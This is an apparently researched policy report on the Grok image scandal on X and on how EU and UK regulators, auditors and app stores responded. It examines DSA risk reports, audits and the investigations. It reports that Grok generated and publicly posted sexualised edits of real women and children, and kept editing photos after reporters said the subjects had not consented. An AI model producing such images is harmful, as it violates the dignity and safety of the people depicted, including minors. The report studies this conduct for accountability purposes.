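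Musk, xAI and X did not answer the Post's questions. In January Musk had said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts sometimes has unexpected results, and that the company fixes such bugs immediately. Many of the requests that Fontana and colleagues classified simply asked for more revealing clothes, which does not fit his hacking explanation well. After the scandal, xAI advertised new safety jobs.

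X's safety teams repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, two of the Post's sources said. The teams also found it hard to work out whom to contact at xAI. Nine months after the merger, X's moderators apparently had more trouble getting help from the developer than a customer with a supplier's support line would, although easier coordination is supposed to be an advantage of an integrated company.

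X caught child abuse images mainly by matching uploads against a database of known ones, a method that misses pictures Grok has just made. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still up on 15 January, and that some X had removed could still be opened through direct links. Even in February and March, nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed, so X could have started reducing the abuse by acting on those accounts.

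### App stores and advertisers

Apple and Google both prohibit this kind of material in their app stores. In a letter, US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked them to remove X and Grok, and contrasted the companies' inaction with their quick removal of other apps (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Twenty-eight advocacy groups made the same demand. Neither company removed either app or gave a public explanation, although both had removed "nudifying" apps from smaller developers.

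Apple had intervened privately. In a letter to the senators on 30 January, which NBC News later obtained, Apple said it had found both X and Grok in breach of its rules and had demanded a plan for moderating content. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reports that Apple rejected an update from xAI because the changes "didn't go far enough". Apple then accepted a revised version of X but not of Grok, and warned that it might remove Grok from the store. It later approved a further version of Grok. This is Apple's own account, and NBC found that users could still get around some of the restrictions. xAI replied that it strictly prohibits non-consensual explicit deepfakes and the use of its tools to undress real people.

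Apple's review was an independent check in one sense, since Apple had the power to refuse and used it. But Apple kept its threat secret, so users and regulators learned nothing from the review at the time. Google has given no comparable account of what it did.

More than 100 companies stopped advertising on X in late 2023 after Musk endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. This time, Popular Information found that 37 major companies, including Apple and Google, had active advertisements on X on 12 January, and none would comment. Digiday's *More focused on advertising than ever before* reports that X's head of advertising claimed that month that 97 of the platform's top 100 advertisers had returned, but gave no names or spending figures when asked. Companies that wanted to leave had to weigh the risk of a lawsuit, because Musk had earlier sued several over what he called an illegal conspiracy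 to withhold advertising. The Media Leader's *Inside the Grok CSAM scandal* also describes political pressure on brands to keep spending.

### Researchers, regulators and courts

Outside researchers worked fastest, with AI Forensics publishing its first count on 5 January, a week after the launch. It could count the images because Grok's account posts them publicly. Nobody has a comparable count for Grok's app and website, where users make images in private.

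X did little to help researchers and sometimes obstructed them. Marsh, head of tech research at AlgorithmWatch, writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform blocked the group's research on AI-generated sexual images. Marsh also found that the problem on X went well beyond Grok, with posts advertising other undressing tools. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its research on hate speech. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending when the Center published its count.

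Regulators in Brussels, London and elsewhere opened investigations in January, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for some weeks. Paris prosecutors extended an existing criminal inquiry to the images, which reflects suspicion rather than a finding of wrongdoing.

Several people have sued xAI. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, filed a case in New York in January over sexualised images of her. She told the Post that Musk was closely involved with Grok's outputs and could have stopped the abuse by himself, though she was also in a custody dispute with him. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March over images a Grok user had made from their photographs, and the British MP Jess Asato sued in June. These cases rest on allegations. *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* warns that victims who asked Grok itself to remove a picture might end up in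 a court of Musk's choosing.

### What common ownership explains

Possible causes of the scandal include the common ownership of Grok and X, Musk's own choices, and the link between an image generator and instant public posting. That link could do the same damage even if different companies owned the generator and the platform.

The link to public posting best explains the scale. Fontana and colleagues point out that an abuser once had to find a tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply did all four. For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, though a video takes more work than a still. But X could have created the same link with a model rented from another company. Perplexity, a separate company, already answers users' questions in public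 threads on X.

Musk's choices explain the kinds of images Grok would make better than common ownership of Grok and X does. AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website, which have the same model and owner but where images reach X only if a user posts them, allowed far more explicit images than X did. The largest image generators from other companies had typically set strict limits on editing pictures of real people, and David Thiel, formerly of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that Grok was "completely unlike" any other such service. The Post reports no test of the same requests on ChatGPT or Gemini, so this comparison rests on company policies and expert opinion. Meta also puts its own image generator into its own platforms, so if Thiel is right, common ownership alone is not enough to produce sexualised images like Grok's. It is not necessary either, since small "nudifying"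 apps make such images without owning a platform.

Common ownership may still explain why the fix took so long. X's safety staff had warned their managers, but those managers answered to the same owner as the model's developers. The surge also benefited both businesses. X reported record engagement, and average daily downloads of the Grok app rose 72 percent from December to January. A separate supplier might have acted sooner to protect its reputation. Microsoft tightened its image generator after fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X in January 2024.

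However, a separately owned X might have been just as slow. In a 2024 audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X, which removed none within three weeks but quickly removed similar images after copyright complaints. This was before xAI bought the platform, though Musk already controlled both. The best evidence that an outsider would have made a difference is that Apple rejected a fix xAI had been ready to release.

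## What the platforms' risk reports and audits said about their own AI

X produced three yearly risk reports before it released Grok's image editor. Vergnolle examined them for a study of how the DSA should have prevented the scandal, and found that none mentioned Grok.

The omission of Grok from the 2023 report is easy to excuse, because X's first assessment was due that August and xAI did not release the chatbot until November. By August 2024, Grok had been available for nine months. X (2025) finished its 2025 report in August 2025. The report covers the year to 30 June, during which xAI bought the platform and users started asking Grok to undress women in photographs.

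### Whether X had to assess Grok

Vergnolle argues that Grok is not a single service, because users can get it in three variants. After looking at company law and the technical links between Grok and X, Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system. It is part of the service if X's Irish subsidiary, which provides the platform in the EU, also provides Grok there. If a sister company provides Grok, it is a related system because X has connected it to the service. X therefore had to assess Grok whichever company in the group runs it.

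This reasoning is easiest to apply to Grok's public account. The private chat window inside X could fall under either heading. The reasoning is hardest to apply to Grok's separate app and website. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* treats them as outside the DSA and warns that this allows "regulatory arbitrage", in which the company restricts Grok on X but leaves the same harmful functions available on Grok.com. But X's reports also left out the public account, so the Commission could fault them without deciding whether the DSA covers the app.

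X gave no reason for leaving Grok out, but other evidence could support its narrower reading. X described the 2025 assessment as covering its "designated service". The Commission designated that service in April 2023, before Grok existed, and until March 2025 the chatbot formally came from a separate company. The DSA's examples of algorithmic systems are also mostly recommender systems. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, concedes this but thinks that generative AI bots are "obviously" algorithmic systems.

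X's better argument is that the DSA requires it to assess the spread of illegal content, and X wrote that it enforces its rules "irrespective of the source of creation". If X's moderators remove illegal pictures regardless of which program made them, then an assessment of how well they find and remove such pictures already covers those made by Grok, and a separate chapter on Grok would only repeat it.

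This works for a picture that someone makes elsewhere and uploads. It works much less well for one that Grok makes and posts itself, because the group can prevent that picture by changing the generator, which it can't do with other companies' tools. A company that assesses only its moderation never has to consider whether to switch the generator off. X also wrote that its assessment covered "related systems (including algorithmic systems)", a phrase from the Act, so it had accepted a scope wider than the platform alone.

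In 2025, X discussed generative AI as a risk that came from outside its platform. It wrote that the "general uptake" of these tools made illegal content more likely, and that this content might then spread on X. Its chapters on child abuse material, copyright and violence against women contain similar statements.

### How child abuse material became a low risk

Vergnolle also criticises X for rating the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The rating describes the risk that X thought was left after its own safeguards. X also judged such material likely or almost certain to appear, rated its severity high and called the damage impossible to remedy.

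X first scores each risk by its probability and severity, without accounting for safeguards. It then grades the safeguards, ranking "managed" above "defined", and multiplies the two scores.

| Risk in X's 2025 report | Before safeguards | X's grade for its safeguards | After safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Critical | Defined | High |
| Illegal hate speech | Critical | Managed | Medium |
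| Threats to public security | High | Defined | Medium |
| Child sexual abuse material | High | Managed | Low |
| Copyright infringement | Low | Defined | Low |

X therefore put child abuse material in the lowest of its three priority tiers for further work, alongside pirated films. If X had graded its own safeguards one step lower, as "defined", child abuse material would presumably have come out as a medium risk, as public security did.

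The public cannot check that grade because X blacked out the number of accounts it had suspended and posts it had removed, along with most of its description of a tool that scans for abuse images. Bernard (2025), in *Platforms Report to EU Regulators Under DSA*, noted that X had also heavily redacted its moderation figures the year before, and that none of the platforms he reviewed seemed fully open about its data and calculations.

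One of the inputs is also doubtful. X estimated how many people each harm reaches partly from the number of user reports, and on that basis gave child abuse material only a "moderate" reach. X acknowledged that user reports are an imperfect measure. They are probably least reliable for this material, since people who look for such images have strong reasons not to report them.

Vergnolle also objects that X understood the protection of minors too narrowly, mostly as checking ages and limiting what young users can see. X counted 381,592 logged-in users under 18 in the EU each month, or 0.6 percent of the total, and treated the small share as a reason to expect less harm. But a stranger can give Grok a photograph of a child who has no account on X.

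### The report after the scandal

X's 2026 report was its first since the scandal. Scott and Jahangir's *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026) found X now acknowledged that AI features can make "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce. But X mostly described this as a risk from content that people make elsewhere and bring to the platform.

Over the winter, Grok's own account flooded X with sexual images. A risk report written after that should focus on Grok more than on other companies' tools, though those tools are also part of the problem.

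X may have had a legal motive for this emphasis. The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to the platform. Anything X admitted about Grok in its next report could become evidence in that case. The DSA asks companies to give a candid account of their own failings to the authority that can fine them. This is a problem for every platform, but especially for one already under investigation.

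### X's two auditors

X hired FTI Consulting, a business advisory firm, for its first DSA audit. FTI's *Independent Audit* (2024) covers the year starting in August 2023. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, compared it with the other 18 audits of that round and found that FTI was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on risk assessment and mitigation.

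FTI objected that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of its data practices but never produced it. FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under that policy, X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, and FTI thought that leaving them up might also create risk. FTI reached no conclusion on X's duty to keep supporting documents because it could not verify that X had kept them.

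None of the failings Albert describes concerns Grok. The missing assessment of data practices comes closest, since training an AI model on users' posts is one such practice. If FTI had pursued this omission, X might have had to describe what it shares with xAI.

In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on risk. Albert reports that X gave as its reasons that the Commission was already investigating it, that the scope of the duties was unclear, and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO. Of the 19 companies whose services had been through two rounds of audits by late 2025, only X and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress had changed auditors.

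BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. It gives no conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, including those on identifying risks, the factors to consider and mitigation. BDO said it had not seen enough of the documents behind the Commission's case to design proper tests. The report therefore leaves open whether Grok belonged in X's risk assessment, because an auditor would have had to decide that under these provisions. The terms of the audit also made X responsible for interpreting the requirements.

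BDO's overall opinion on X was negative, mainly because BDO could not judge those ten provisions. It wrote that without them the opinion would have been "positive with comments".

BDO was following the advice of the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which carried out 17 of the first 19 audits, also belong to it. In its position paper, the group advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on duties that the Commission is investigating, because the Commission may hold evidence the auditors have not seen. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. He cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law allows auditors to abstain in this way.

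The auditors' abstentions would matter less if the Commission worked quickly, since it has stronger powers than any auditor. But it opened its first case against X in December 2023 and still had not ruled on the risk duties two years later. Meanwhile, the public has no auditor's opinion to read, and appeals could prolong the wait by years.

Albert sees the change of auditor as a sign that platforms can replace an inconvenient firm with a more deferential one. This is a plausible explanation of X's decision, but X may have had other reasons, and platforms do not always drop a critical auditor. FTI also audits Pornhub, and Scott and Jahangir report that in 2026 it found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

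### Google, TikTok, Meta and Snapchat

Bernard found surprisingly little new material on the risks of generative AI in the platforms' 2025 reports, except in Google's, although some companies discussed "nudifying" apps and fake images of public figures in scams. A year later, Scott and Jahangir found that companies mentioned generative AI throughout their discussions of harm.

The audit opinions in the table come from the 2024 and 2025 rounds. The conclusions on risk duties come from Albert's comparison, and the overall opinions are based on a count in Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026).

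| Company | From its 2026 risk report | 2024 audit of risk assessment and mitigation | 2025 audit overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | AI makes intimate images cheaper to produce, mostly with tools elsewhere | Negative on both | Negative |
| Google | New risks from people using AI when suicidal and from unhealthy relationships with chatbots | Positive, some with comments | Negative |
| TikTok | AI makes illegal content easier to create; 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated | No conclusion | Negative |
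| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | EU guidelines on protecting minors "fully integrated" | No conclusion | Negative |
| Snapchat | New risks from under-13s on the app and the recruitment of children into crime | Positive, some with comments | Positive with comments |

The new risks Google reported are the most relevant to built-in AI, because they arise between a person and a chatbot even if no content spreads. X and TikTok wrote about AI mainly as a source of content that moderators have to handle. The entries for Meta and Snapchat concern children's safety in general, not Meta AI or My AI. None of the entries is a company's rating of its own assistant or image generator.

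TikTok's 75.7 million labels cover the year to 31 March 2026, an average of about 207,000 a day. TikTok applied roughly 70 percent of them automatically. Scott and Jahangir note that it is unclear whether the labelled content was all the synthetic content on the platform. The total also doesn't show how many of the videos were made with TikTok's own AI tools, so it is a better measure of the labelling system than of TikTok's AI.

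The overall audit opinions are little help in comparing the companies. Compact counted 21 published audits in the 2025 round, and all but two, those of Snapchat and the adult site Stripchat, were negative. One failed duty among dozens is enough for a negative opinion, and BDO's audit of X shows that missing conclusions can also lead to one. The conclusions on individual duties were much more favorable. KPMG (2026) calculated that 79 percent were positive, up from 72 percent in the first round, and that the negative share had fallen from 11 percent to 6 percent.

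Auditors were especially cautious about ad hoc risk assessments. Albert found that the first-round auditors of Google Search, AliExpress and Booking.com recommended staff training and clearer internal policies on when to do one. They did not tell the companies that a particular feature should have had an assessment before launch, which would have required them to decide for themselves what "critical" means. EY audits Google's services and stayed on for the next round, according to Google (2025). An auditor that takes this approach will make sure that a company has a procedure for assessing new AI features, but may never check whether the company applied it to the right ones.

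### My AI and the British regulator

Snapchat had the best 2025 audit of the five companies and relies on outside suppliers' models, but the two facts may be unrelated. X would have received the same opinion as Snapchat without the ten provisions that BDO declined to judge. Snapchat's auditor had no such gaps to report because the Commission had not yet opened a case against the company. The Commission has since opened one about the protection of minors, based partly on Snapchat's risk reports from 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to its announcement.

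The DSA is also hard to apply to My AI, because people talk to it in a chat and Snapchat's designation excludes messaging. Data protection law applies wherever a company processes personal data, including in private conversations, so the fullest official examination of My AI's risks took place under British data protection law.

Snap gave its chatbot, My AI, to its paying British subscribers in February 2023 and to its other British users that April. British law requires a company to assess the risks before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to endanger people's rights. In October 2023 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, issued a preliminary enforcement notice against Snap. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not adequately assessed My AI's privacy risks before the launch, particularly for users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could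 have forced Snap to withdraw the chatbot in the UK until it had made a proper assessment.

Snap kept My AI running and revised its assessment. In May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a final notice, satisfied that the new assessment complied with the law and that Snap had put suitable safeguards in place. It told other companies to treat the case as a warning.

OpenAI's role as the supplier had not prevented the problem. Snap had the duty to assess My AI, and it knew how many of its users were teenagers and what they did in the app. A supplier that sells the same model to thousands of customers has little reason to study one customer's users so closely. If an independent supplier strengthens the checks on built-in AI, it apparently does so through its usage rules and the threat of withdrawing its model, rather than by improving the platform's risk assessment.

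The ICO got a better assessment from Snap about seven months after issuing its preliminary notice. FTI got nothing comparable from X, although FTI's criticisms were just as specific. The ICO could take the product off the market, whereas X could reject FTI's advice without immediate consequences and hire another firm. The reviewer's power to act if the company refused seems to have mattered more than who owned the model.

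### Safeguards that exist and safeguards that work

A company can comply with these duties and still leave its users unsafe. *Measuring Risk II* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compared the EU risk reports of Snap and YouTube with evidence from American lawsuits. Snap cited Family Center, its parental controls, more than 40 times in its risk assessment. Documents from the lawsuits indicate that 0.33 percent of teenage users were enrolled, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute. An auditor could confirm that Family Center works exactly as Snap describes even though it protects very few teenagers.

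The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk I* describes similar gaps between public claims and internal evidence at Meta and TikTok. These comparisons concern children's safety across the platforms rather than chatbots in particular, and documents from a lawsuit tend to show a company at its worst. But the researchers learned how many families used the controls only because a court case revealed the number. According to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, civil society groups had already complained that the first round of reports lacked solid data on safeguards.

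The risks of new AI features can also be hard to identify. BDO cautioned in its audit of X that companies identify systemic risks using known dangers and expert judgment, so they may miss "new or unprecedented events". Grok's image editor was new in December 2025, but people had already abused similar tools.

X might have assessed Grok in a separate document that the public has never seen, so its silence about Grok does not prove that it never assessed it. X wrote in 2025 that it evaluates any feature likely to have a critical impact, both before and after launch, and the law lets it remove confidential material from what it publishes. The Commission can demand any such document and check whether X wrote it before or after the launch.

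## The cases against X in Brussels and London

The European Commission was asking X about its risks more than two years before the Grok scandal. X submitted its first risk assessment 17 days after the deadline of 28 August 2023. In December 2023 the Commission opened four cases against the company, according to its *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). It decided three of them two years later and fined X. The Commission had still not resolved its questions about how X manages risk when Grok began digitally undressing people in public threads.

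### The €120 million fine

The fine of 5 December 2025 was the first that the Commission imposed under the DSA, as Pingen (2026) notes in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission found that X had misled users with its verification badges, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers. The fine did not concern Grok. Republicans on the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives obtained the confidential decision and published it in January 2026. *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) examines the evidence.

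Twitter used to confirm who someone was before it gave them a blue checkmark. X sold the same checkmark to anonymous subscribers and showed their replies more prominently. Its reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each application. The Commission concluded that people would trust these accounts because they would assume X had confirmed who ran them.

X's advertising archive let people search for only one advertiser in one country at a time, so it was little use for finding campaigns they didn't already know about. X also made users wait three minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one. A French research institute found in the archive only 58 percent of the advertisements that a sample of French users had seen in 2023 and 2024.

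The third breach matters most for built-in AI, because it concerns researchers' access to public data such as Grok's replies. In the autumn of 2023, X offered researchers free access to 1,500 posts a month or a commercial service costing up to $5,000. They could also apply through an email address, but X had not publicised it and approved nobody through it. X then introduced an application form, but approved no one until 26 January 2024. By May it had rejected 95.8 percent of applications, some of them only because the researchers worked outside the EU.

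Successful applicants could normally download a million posts a month for six months, a tenth of what Twitter had once given academics. At that rate, a researcher would have needed over four months to collect the 4.4 million images that Grok's account posted in nine days around New Year 2026. A sample is enough to estimate how common sexualised images were, but it contains few of the worst cases because they are rare.

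X's terms also forbid scraping, which means using a program to collect what a website displays. The Commission considered scraping necessary for research into X's ranking system. Researchers can't learn from a download of posts which users X showed them to. The obstacles undermined research into several systemic risks, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

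X objected that the Commission had given too little guidance and that using companies' risk assessment reports as evidence against them would create bad incentives. The incentives argument did not prevent the fine, but the problem is real, and X has even more reason to raise it over Grok.

X had 60 working days to explain how it would change the badges, and 90 to deal with the archive and researchers' access. The Commission accepted X's plan on 15 July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) and Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). If X does not comply, the Commission can impose further payments of up to 5 percent of daily worldwide turnover, according to Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026).

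X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support the company. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied that the Commission had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend its position. X's agreement to change its practices does not end the appeal.

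### What the Commission is investigating about Grok

The European Commission opened its Grok case on 26 January 2026. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being. It is also investigating whether X sent it an ad hoc risk assessment before launching Grok's riskiest functions. The Commission wrote in its announcement that the risks "seem to have materialised", but it had not yet made a finding. The investigation was still open when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026.

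The question about the ad hoc assessment should be the easiest to answer, because the Commission knows whether X sent the report before the launch. If X sent no report, it can still argue that the law did not require one, since the meaning of "critical impact" is unsettled. The Commission's announcement refers to Grok functions "with a critical impact on X's risk profile", which suggests that its officials already think the functions meet that standard, though a court might disagree.

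*European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) describes the ad hoc report as something X must now produce. The Commission's wording, however, concerns a duty that applied before deployment, so a report written after the scandal might help the investigators but could not satisfy that duty.

The Commission also extended its older investigation of X's ranking system to cover whether X has dealt with the risks of using Grok to choose the posts people see, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026) explains. This part of the case has had less attention than the images but could prove more important. A ranking system that favours certain subjects or opinions is harder to spot than pictures anyone could see in Grok's replies, because it leaves few traces in any one feed. To detect it, outsiders would need the kind of data that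 X had refused to give them.

Bellissens notes that the Commission could impose measures if X made no significant changes, or accept commitments from it. X had announced its main restrictions on Grok 12 days before the case opened, which weakened the argument for an emergency order. Commitments would probably end the case sooner than a full decision would. But Vergnolle wants the Commission to use the case to decide what counts as a "related system", so that platforms can't leave integrated services out of their reports. Commitments might fix Grok without answering that question, and the next company to add a chatbot would face the same uncertainty.

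### What counts as an adequate risk assessment

Other cases from 2026 give a fair idea of the standard the Commission will apply to X. It fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, €200 million over a risk assessment that relied on general information about online shopping. According to *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), Temu had not properly examined its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. Sarah K writes for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, but the fine is a formal finding.

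In November the European Commission issued preliminary findings about TikTok's "For You" feed. It is concerned that the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). If someone keeps watching videos about weight loss, the algorithm treats this as a sign of interest and recommends more. The Commission provisionally found that TikTok neither assessed this effect adequately nor did enough to reduce it. TikTok disputes the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

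TikTok's feed is a built-in AI system, and the alleged harm can occur without any illegal posts. A single video about sadness may be harmless or even comforting. A company therefore has to assess this risk by studying what its own system does over time, not by counting the bad posts its moderators remove.

On 3 December, Meta received preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) faults the company for not adequately assessing how likely and severe the scams were, or the particular tactics scammers use, such as showing an AI-generated politician or celebrity who seems to have profited from an investment. The Commission also believes Meta failed to learn from experience, because the risk stayed largely the same through its first four yearly reports. Meta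 can now examine the file and reply.

In preliminary findings, the Commission had already called Meta's assessment of under-13s on its platforms "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence about how many children used them.

To satisfy the Commission, a platform would therefore have to examine its own product, use evidence from outside the company, study how people abuse the product, and change safeguards that don't work. X's 2025 report, which never mentioned Grok, looks weak by this standard. It discussed AI in general terms, much as Temu discussed online shopping, whereas Meta had at least identified scam advertisements as a risk.

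But X can reasonably reply that it completed that report in August 2025, before the Commission issued any of these findings, and that the ones about TikTok and Meta are still provisional. The Commission can answer that the Act already required companies to be diligent and to assess risks specific to their services. X may find its defence harder to use for its 2026 report, which still treated AI images mostly as other companies' problem.

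### Whose turnover sets the limit

The maximum DSA fine is 6 percent of the provider's worldwide turnover, so it depends on who counts as the provider. The Commission addressed its decision on X to four parties, which it collectively called "the provider of X": X's Irish subsidiary, X Holdings Corp., X.AI Holdings Corp. and Elon Musk. It took this approach from EU competition law, which presumes that a company controls any subsidiary it wholly owns. Unless the parent proves otherwise, the Commission may treat the companies as one economic unit.

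The difference can be large. Based on 2025 revenue, the maximum fine for SpaceX's AI business alone would be $192 million. For TikTok, the maximum is 6 percent of the turnover of its parent company, ByteDance, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would allow a fine of about $11.2 billion.

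SpaceX bought xAI a week after the Commission opened the Grok case. If the Commission keeps to its reasoning, SpaceX now counts as part of the provider, and its revenue from rockets and satellites could raise the maximum fine. The DSA bases that maximum on turnover in the financial year before the decision, so a decision in 2027 would use turnover from 2026, when SpaceX owned X for eleven months.

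SpaceX could reply that it didn't own X when Grok's editor launched. Competition law generally does not hold a buyer responsible for what a company did before the purchase. But any failure to reduce Grok's risks that continued after February 2026 would have happened under SpaceX's ownership. Naming Musk personally means the revenue of his other companies might also count, though the Commission would have to show that they and X form one economic unit.

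The actual fine can be far below the limit, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The €120 million fine was worth about $137 million in September 2026. SpaceX's AI business lost that much roughly every eight days in 2025.

The Commission's definition of the provider also affects its case on Grok. If xAI's holding company is part of the provider of X, X can hardly argue that Grok is another company's product. The US Justice Department seems to object to this reasoning in its complaint about companies outside the EU's jurisdiction. The court's ruling on blue checkmarks could therefore decide how easily the Commission can treat a platform and its AI developer as one company.

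### Ofcom's case

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, acted before the Commission. It contacted X on 5 January 2026, a week after the editor's launch, and opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to prevent it, and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Platforms must also reassess the risk before any significant change to the service, which appears to be a lower threshold than the DSA's "critical impact".

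X announced new restrictions two days after the case opened. In a note the next day, Ofcom (2026) welcomed them but said it still wanted to know what had gone wrong. It sent X legally binding requests for information, and in February and March its researchers tested X, and Grok on X, using accounts Ofcom managed, according to Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026).

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the investigation. It had found that, under specific conditions, accounts without a verified age could open pornographic posts on X that should have been behind an age check. This fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X corrected it immediately, and Ofcom stopped investigating X's duties to protect children from harmful content, without deciding whether X had broken them. It is now focusing on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material.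 Ofcom says in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that the narrower scope should help the case move faster. As of that update, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding that X broke the law.

In covering the October update, however, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported, alongside Ofcom's statements, that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented. It credited Reuters, but the result appears to come from a much older test. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes how nine Reuters reporters gave Grok a series of prompts after X announced its January restrictions. Grok edited photographs even after the reporters said the people in them were victims of abuse.

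By then, Grok's public account was no longer producing the same volume of sexualised pictures, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, so the restrictions on public posting had worked better than those on the chatbot itself. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation in June found explicit AI-generated material still on Grok's platform. Neither result shows how Grok responded to such requests in October. Ofcom also disclosed further restrictions on Grok that month, which is another reason not to treat the Reuters test as current.

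### Chatbots that British law leaves out

Ofcom is investigating X but not xAI, although one group owns both. The Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, services that publish pornography, and services where users share content with each other. In February, Ofcom (2026) explained that a chatbot falls outside the Act if people can talk only to the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases, and it cannot make pornography.

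Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks Grok to put her in a bikini. If Grok's account posts the result on X, the Online Safety Act's rules on illegal content can apply. If he makes the same picture in the separate Grok app and keeps it, those rules don't apply, even though the same model produced it. If the picture is pornographic, the Act requires the service to keep children from seeing it, but this doesn't protect the woman in the photograph. Ofcom therefore said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images.

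The Act regulates services by type, regardless of who owns them. Ofcom can therefore examine how pictures spread on X but not how the model makes them in private, even though common ownership is supposed to give regulators a single company to pursue.

Other parts of British law cover some of the gap. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime to create an intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one, but that law targets the person who makes the request. The ICO, which had earlier examined Snapchat's chatbot, is investigating X and xAI. It is examining Grok's development and use, and whether the companies built in proper safeguards against harmful images made from personal data. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jess Asato, the MP who sued over images of herself, wants the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into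 Grok. If she wins, her private lawsuit will have forced a change to the model that Ofcom couldn't order in this case.

The British government recognised the gap within weeks. City AM reported on 16 February that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, planned to bring AI chatbots under the Act. A rule for all chatbots would also cover those from companies with no social platform, and it would remove an incentive for companies that have one to move their riskiest features into a separate app.

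### Actions elsewhere

Authorities outside Brussels and London have used several powers. Besides the temporary blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, governments demanded internal data or threatened to suspend X and Grok, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. California opened an investigation into sexualised images of children, as SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* reports. In France, where a criminal inquiry into X was already under way, prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value, according to a Le Monde report that Vergnolle cites. If they could prove this, the case would be about deliberate conduct rather than weak safeguards.

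### Speed and effect

By early December 2026, the main cases had reached very different stages.

| Case | Latest step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| X: badges, advertising archive, researchers' data | €120 million fine, December 2025 | Breach found; X is appealing |
| X: Grok's risks and the ad hoc assessment | Case opened, January 2026 | Under investigation |
| X: ranking system, including the use of Grok | Investigation extended, January 2026 | Under investigation |
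| X: illegal content under British law | Scope narrowed, October 2026 | Under investigation |
| Temu: risk assessment | €200 million fine, 2026 | Breach found |
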